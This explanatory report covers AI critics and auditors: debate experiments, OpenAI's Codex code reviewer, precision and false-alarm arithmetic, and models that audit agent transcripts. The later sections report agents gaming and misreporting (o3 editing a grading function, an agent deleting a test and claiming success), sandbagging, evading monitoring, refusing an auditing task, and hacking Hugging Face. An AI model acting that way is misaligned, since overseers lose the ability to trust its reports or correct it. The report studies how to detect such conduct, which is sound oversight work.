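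All of these judges were models, so the results may not apply to people. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The human experiments compare debate with consultancy or with people's earlier answers, so they do not show what a reply adds to a critique. A reply seems most likely to help people who lack the time or knowledge to check an objection themselves.

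### Choosing how to present a critique

The evidence best supports attaching each objection to something the reader can check, such as a line of code, a quoted passage or a failing test. The law students had objections of this kind, while the raters who read about the film did not. Shi and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict.

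Whether to show a verdict should depend on how often the AI is right on that kind of work. A verdict with evidence saves time and does little damage when the assistant is reliable, but if it is often wrong, leaving the verdict out or giving the case for each option is safer. To choose between these approaches, developers need to measure people's accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong answers, because an overall average can hide a large loss of accuracy in one of the two cases.

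Shi and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, though they did not test this. People still seem open to persuasion after they have given an answer. Carro and colleagues' participants all chose a statement before reading the debate, and many still changed their minds.

When several people review the same work, giving them all the same critique may make their judgments less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small trial in which four people read a shared AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement could mean that the critique was right, or only that all four people had read it. Discussion may not help either. When Carro and colleagues had groups talk after reading a debate, accuracy barely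 changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Giving each reviewer a different critique and collecting their votes separately would preserve more of the differences that make people useful as checkers.

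## How do critics perform in everyday use?

Code review is one of the main everyday uses of critic models. A programmer who wants to change shared software submits a pull request, a set of proposed edits that someone else checks before they are added to the main code. OpenAI trained a critic to review pull requests as part of its coding model, Codex. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues described how OpenAI built this critic and how programmers responded to it.

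### Seeing the whole codebase

CriticGPT read one short program at a time. Most later attempts at automated code review gave a model only the edited lines, sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but many bugs depend on code elsewhere. Suppose an edit makes a search function return nothing, instead of an empty list, when it finds no results. The edited lines look fine, but a function in another file that loops over the results will now crash. A reviewer with access to the whole repository can find that file. If it can also run code, it can test for the crash with a search that has no results.

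Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 both abilities and found that it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it for code review improved it further. When people graded comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, GPT-5 given only the edited lines found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. The trained reviewer's comments were less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

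These grades are uncertain. In a talk about the project, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers struggle to judge a comment on code they do not maintain. Trębacz had several times dismissed a comment on their own code, then found after an hour's work that the reviewer was right.

The team traded some recall for higher precision because programmers stop using a reviewer that is slow or noisy. Users can shift this balance by telling the reviewer to report only the most critical problems, every problem it finds, or something in between. Projects can also put their own review rules in a file called AGENTS.md. According to OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex*, the current product also offers a separate security review.

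### When is a comment worth making?

Trębacz and colleagues express the aim as a formula. The reviewer should make the comments with the highest value, where:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the reviewer is 80% sure that an edit lets users read files outside "/safedir". Dealing with the problem after release would take 600 minutes, and checking the reviewer's comment takes 10. If the comment is wrong, the programmer wastes another 20 minutes rewriting code that worked. The comment therefore saves an average of (0.8 × 600) − 10 − (0.2 × 20) = 466 minutes.

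Now suppose the reviewer is 40% sure that a variable name is misleading. A better name would save 5 minutes, checking takes 3, and a false alarm again wastes 20. The expected value of commenting is 2 − 3 − 12 = −13 minutes, so the reviewer should keep quiet. Even a comment that is certainly correct can have a negative value. A comment about a spelling mistake in somebody's private research notes, for example, saves almost no time and still takes time to read.

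Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worthwhile:

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

For the security hole, the threshold is 30/620, or about 5%. By this estimate, the reviewer should report almost any suspicion of a serious bug. The team's choice to put precision first makes more sense if false alarms also reduce trust. Programmers who see too many may start to ignore the reviewer, including its correct comments. If a false alarm therefore does as much harm as losing 300 minutes instead of 20, the threshold rises to 34%.

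### Why a good critic can raise mostly false alarms

The probability that a comment is correct depends on both the critic and how common flaws are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes are seriously flawed. A critic with 80% recall flags 40 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 950 sound changes, or about 48, more than half of its alarms are false.

The table shows what happens to the same 1,000 changes when one of these numbers differs:

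| Flawed changes | Recall | Sound changes wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 5% | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 50 | 100% | 5% | 50 | 48 | 51% |
| 50 | 80% | 1% | 40 | 10 | 81% |
| 200 | 80% | 5% | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 5% | 8 | 50 | 14% |

Perfect recall would barely improve this critic's precision, because the false alarms come from the much larger group of sound changes. Wrongly flagging 1% of those changes instead of 5% would improve it far more. A critic tested on a set of programs in which half contain planted bugs (last row) will be much less precise on ordinary code, where serious bugs are rarer.

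Changes the critic doesn't flag are also less likely to be flawed. In the original example, 10 of the roughly 912 unflagged changes have a serious flaw, so a clean review lowers the chance of one from 5% to about 1%. That reduction is useful, but a critic that reviews many changes can still miss many flaws. In October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. At the invented rates used here, it would miss about 1,000 serious flaws and raise about 4,750 false alarms every day.

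### One critic for training and another for people

False alarms matter less when a critic helps supply the reward for training a generator, because no programmer has to check each one. Trębacz and colleagues therefore let their training-time checks be over-sensitive, so that as few errors as possible earn a reward. These checks can also use extra information about the task, which makes it easier to tell whether the generator followed its instructions. A reviewer of real pull requests often has to guess what the programmer intended, and a wrong guess produces a false alarm.

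The team warns that using one critic for both jobs could make it bad at both. A generator optimized too strongly to satisfy an over-sensitive critic may become overly cautious or adopt a stilted style. Because the generator and the reviewer are the same underlying model, those habits could spread to the reviews people read. OpenAI trains Codex to review for people as a separate task, and monitors how well the resulting reviewer grades Codex's own code.

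### What OpenAI's figures can show

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. This isn't an error rate, because some of the comments are false alarms and the reviewer presumably missed flaws in some of the other 64%.

Authors change their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on pull requests written by people. Within OpenAI, the figure is 52.7%. An edit is decent evidence that the author found the comment useful, though authors can also follow bad advice or ignore good advice. Codex often helps with the edits too, which makes it easier to act on a comment without much thought.

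Trębacz and colleagues also use the comparison between 46% and 53% to check for a more worrying problem, that Codex might learn to write code that gets past its own reviewer. Because the two rates are similar, they conclude that the reviewer's oversight is not being meaningfully weakened, though they concede that the two kinds of pull request differ. A more basic difficulty is that both rates count only the comments the reviewer made. If Codex began to write bugs that the reviewer could never detect, the reviewer would not comment on them, and the 46% would not change.

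A test with known bugs is more informative. The team collected problems that an earlier review model had found in OpenAI's code and people had confirmed, then varied how much computation the reviewer could use to find them again. Even with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. More computation mostly reduced false alarms. This supports the idea that checking code can take less computation than writing it.

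However, the reviewer found more of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as its budget shrank. The reviewer may share Codex's blind spots, or the Codex bugs in the test may have been harder to find. The test probably understates any blind spot, because a related model had already caught every bug in it.

OpenAI also reports that more than 80% of the reactions programmers leave on the reviewer's comments are positive, and that fewer accepted pull requests need a bug fix later. It doesn't compare either result with similar changes that went through without the reviewer. The coding models were improving over the same period, so there might have been fewer bug fixes anyway. To find out, a company could switch the reviewer off for a random sample of low-risk changes and count the bugs that turn up later with and without it.

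### Newer evidence from 2026

OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes a more demanding test by a customer. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, ran Codex on past pull requests that had contributed to real incidents. In more than 10 cases, about 22% of those examined, the engineers responsible for the incident said Codex's feedback would have made a difference. No other tool that Datadog tried did as well. Human reviewers had approved all of these changes, so Codex was finding problems that people had missed, which CriticGPT's test on natural bugs could not show.

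The engineers already knew what had gone wrong, though, and a vague warning looks more useful in hindsight than it would have at the time. The test also contained no harmless changes, so a reviewer that objected to everything could do well on it. OpenAI gives no count of false alarms.

Outside researchers who studied public projects found less favorable results. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that the projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, significantly less than the share they adopted from people. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones did. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research in which programmers left 60–70% of AI comments unresolved. It also notes that they acted more often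 on comments that were short, included code and came in response to a request.

These rates are consistent with OpenAI's 52.7% because they cover many different tools and projects, and adopting a specific piece of suggested code is a stricter test than making any edit after a comment. But they make it risky to assume that a reviewer will do as well elsewhere as it does at the company that built it.

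*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes two studies of how AI critics affect the review as a whole. In a controlled study, expert programmers who saw AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones. They saved no time and felt no more confident. In a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company, programmers acted on many of the AI's comments, yet pull requests took longer on average to close. Programmers can therefore make many edits in response to a critic with little or no improvement in what matters most. Many of the edits may fix things that would never have caused trouble.

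This matters more if the critic is the only reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in popular open-source projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI agents, and 16% had a recorded review that involved a person. Some maintainers will have read the code without leaving a comment. Still, Trębacz reported that people at OpenAI had already begun to rely on the reviewer for verification, and warned that they might take its approval as proof that code is safe to release.

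### Can AI models audit the records of other agents?

Coding agents also leave long records of what they did, and hardly anyone has time to read them, so companies and researchers increasingly use models to search these records for misconduct. These auditors are closer to verifiers than to critics because they mainly give verdicts, but they have the same problem with false alarms as critics do.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a large investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A swarm of agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and left about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the incident and warned that its AI analysts may have made errors that nobody caught. One analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it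 was reading.

To measure how reliable such auditors are, Hall and Thompson used a dataset that METR (2025) had built from 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. People had checked some of the records for reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to get a better score, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. In one case of reward hacking, OpenAI's o3 found that it shared a software library with the program that graded it, and edited the grading function so that every answer would pass.

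The auditors were general-purpose models given a prompt but no special training, including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When Hall and Thompson set the threshold so that auditors flagged 5% of innocent records, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Every auditor caught the o3 case. Thresholds that caught more misconduct also raised more false alarms. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the task, though a different prompt might have worked.

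The result for sandbagging is probably optimistic. METR searched its records for natural cases and found none that it could confirm, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and then had another model delete any mention of the instruction from the written reasoning. Many of the examples are obvious. In one, the model writes that it wants to look weaker and lists the errors it will make. METR's tests also showed that auditors need to see this reasoning to detect sandbagging well, so an agent that underperformed without writing about it would be much harder to catch.

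METR did not choose its records to be representative, so they can't show how common misconduct is in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives a rough estimate based on 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent failed to convert a test to a new format, deleted it, and then announced that it had converted the tests.

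Suppose an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate checked 1,000 sessions, 20 of which contained one of these behaviours. It would catch 16 of the 20 and wrongly flag 49 other sessions, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be false. A team that wanted to punish or repair every case would have to read all 65 flagged sessions and would still miss four cases.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are not good enough where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The second claim may seem odd when most of the alarms are false, but the false alarms can be subtracted if their rate is known:

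share of sessions flagged = recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)

With 6.5% of sessions flagged, 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, the estimated prevalence is 2%, which is correct. But the estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 6%, the same 6.5% would imply a prevalence of only 0.7%. The method therefore works for rare misconduct only if someone has carefully measured the false-alarm rate on the same kind of records. It is safer for common misconduct.

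### A plan for a model trained to oversee others

General-purpose models may not be the best auditors. Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for studying AI systems, plans to train a model specifically for oversight. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026) describes the plan as a series of stages with tests along the way. The full system does not yet exist.

The oversight model would turn a question about another AI system into a short Python program. To test for sandbagging, for example, the program could give the system 20 tasks of some type, once labeled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. A judge model would rate the skill of each reply from 0 to 10, and the program would report sandbagging if the average were more than 1.5 points lower with the label. The oversight model would look for types of task where this happens, and anyone could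 run the program to check.

During training, the model would learn to predict some of the outputs of many such programs from the others. Running the programs supplies the correct answers, so the training would need no human labels, and Steinhardt argues that the data "can never be wrong". This is true of what a program prints, but the program may not measure what the person wanted to know. In the sandbagging example, the ratings come from an ordinary judge model, Qwen3-32B. If the judge gives lower ratings to replies to labelled tasks because of some harmless feature, the program will report sandbagging where there is none.
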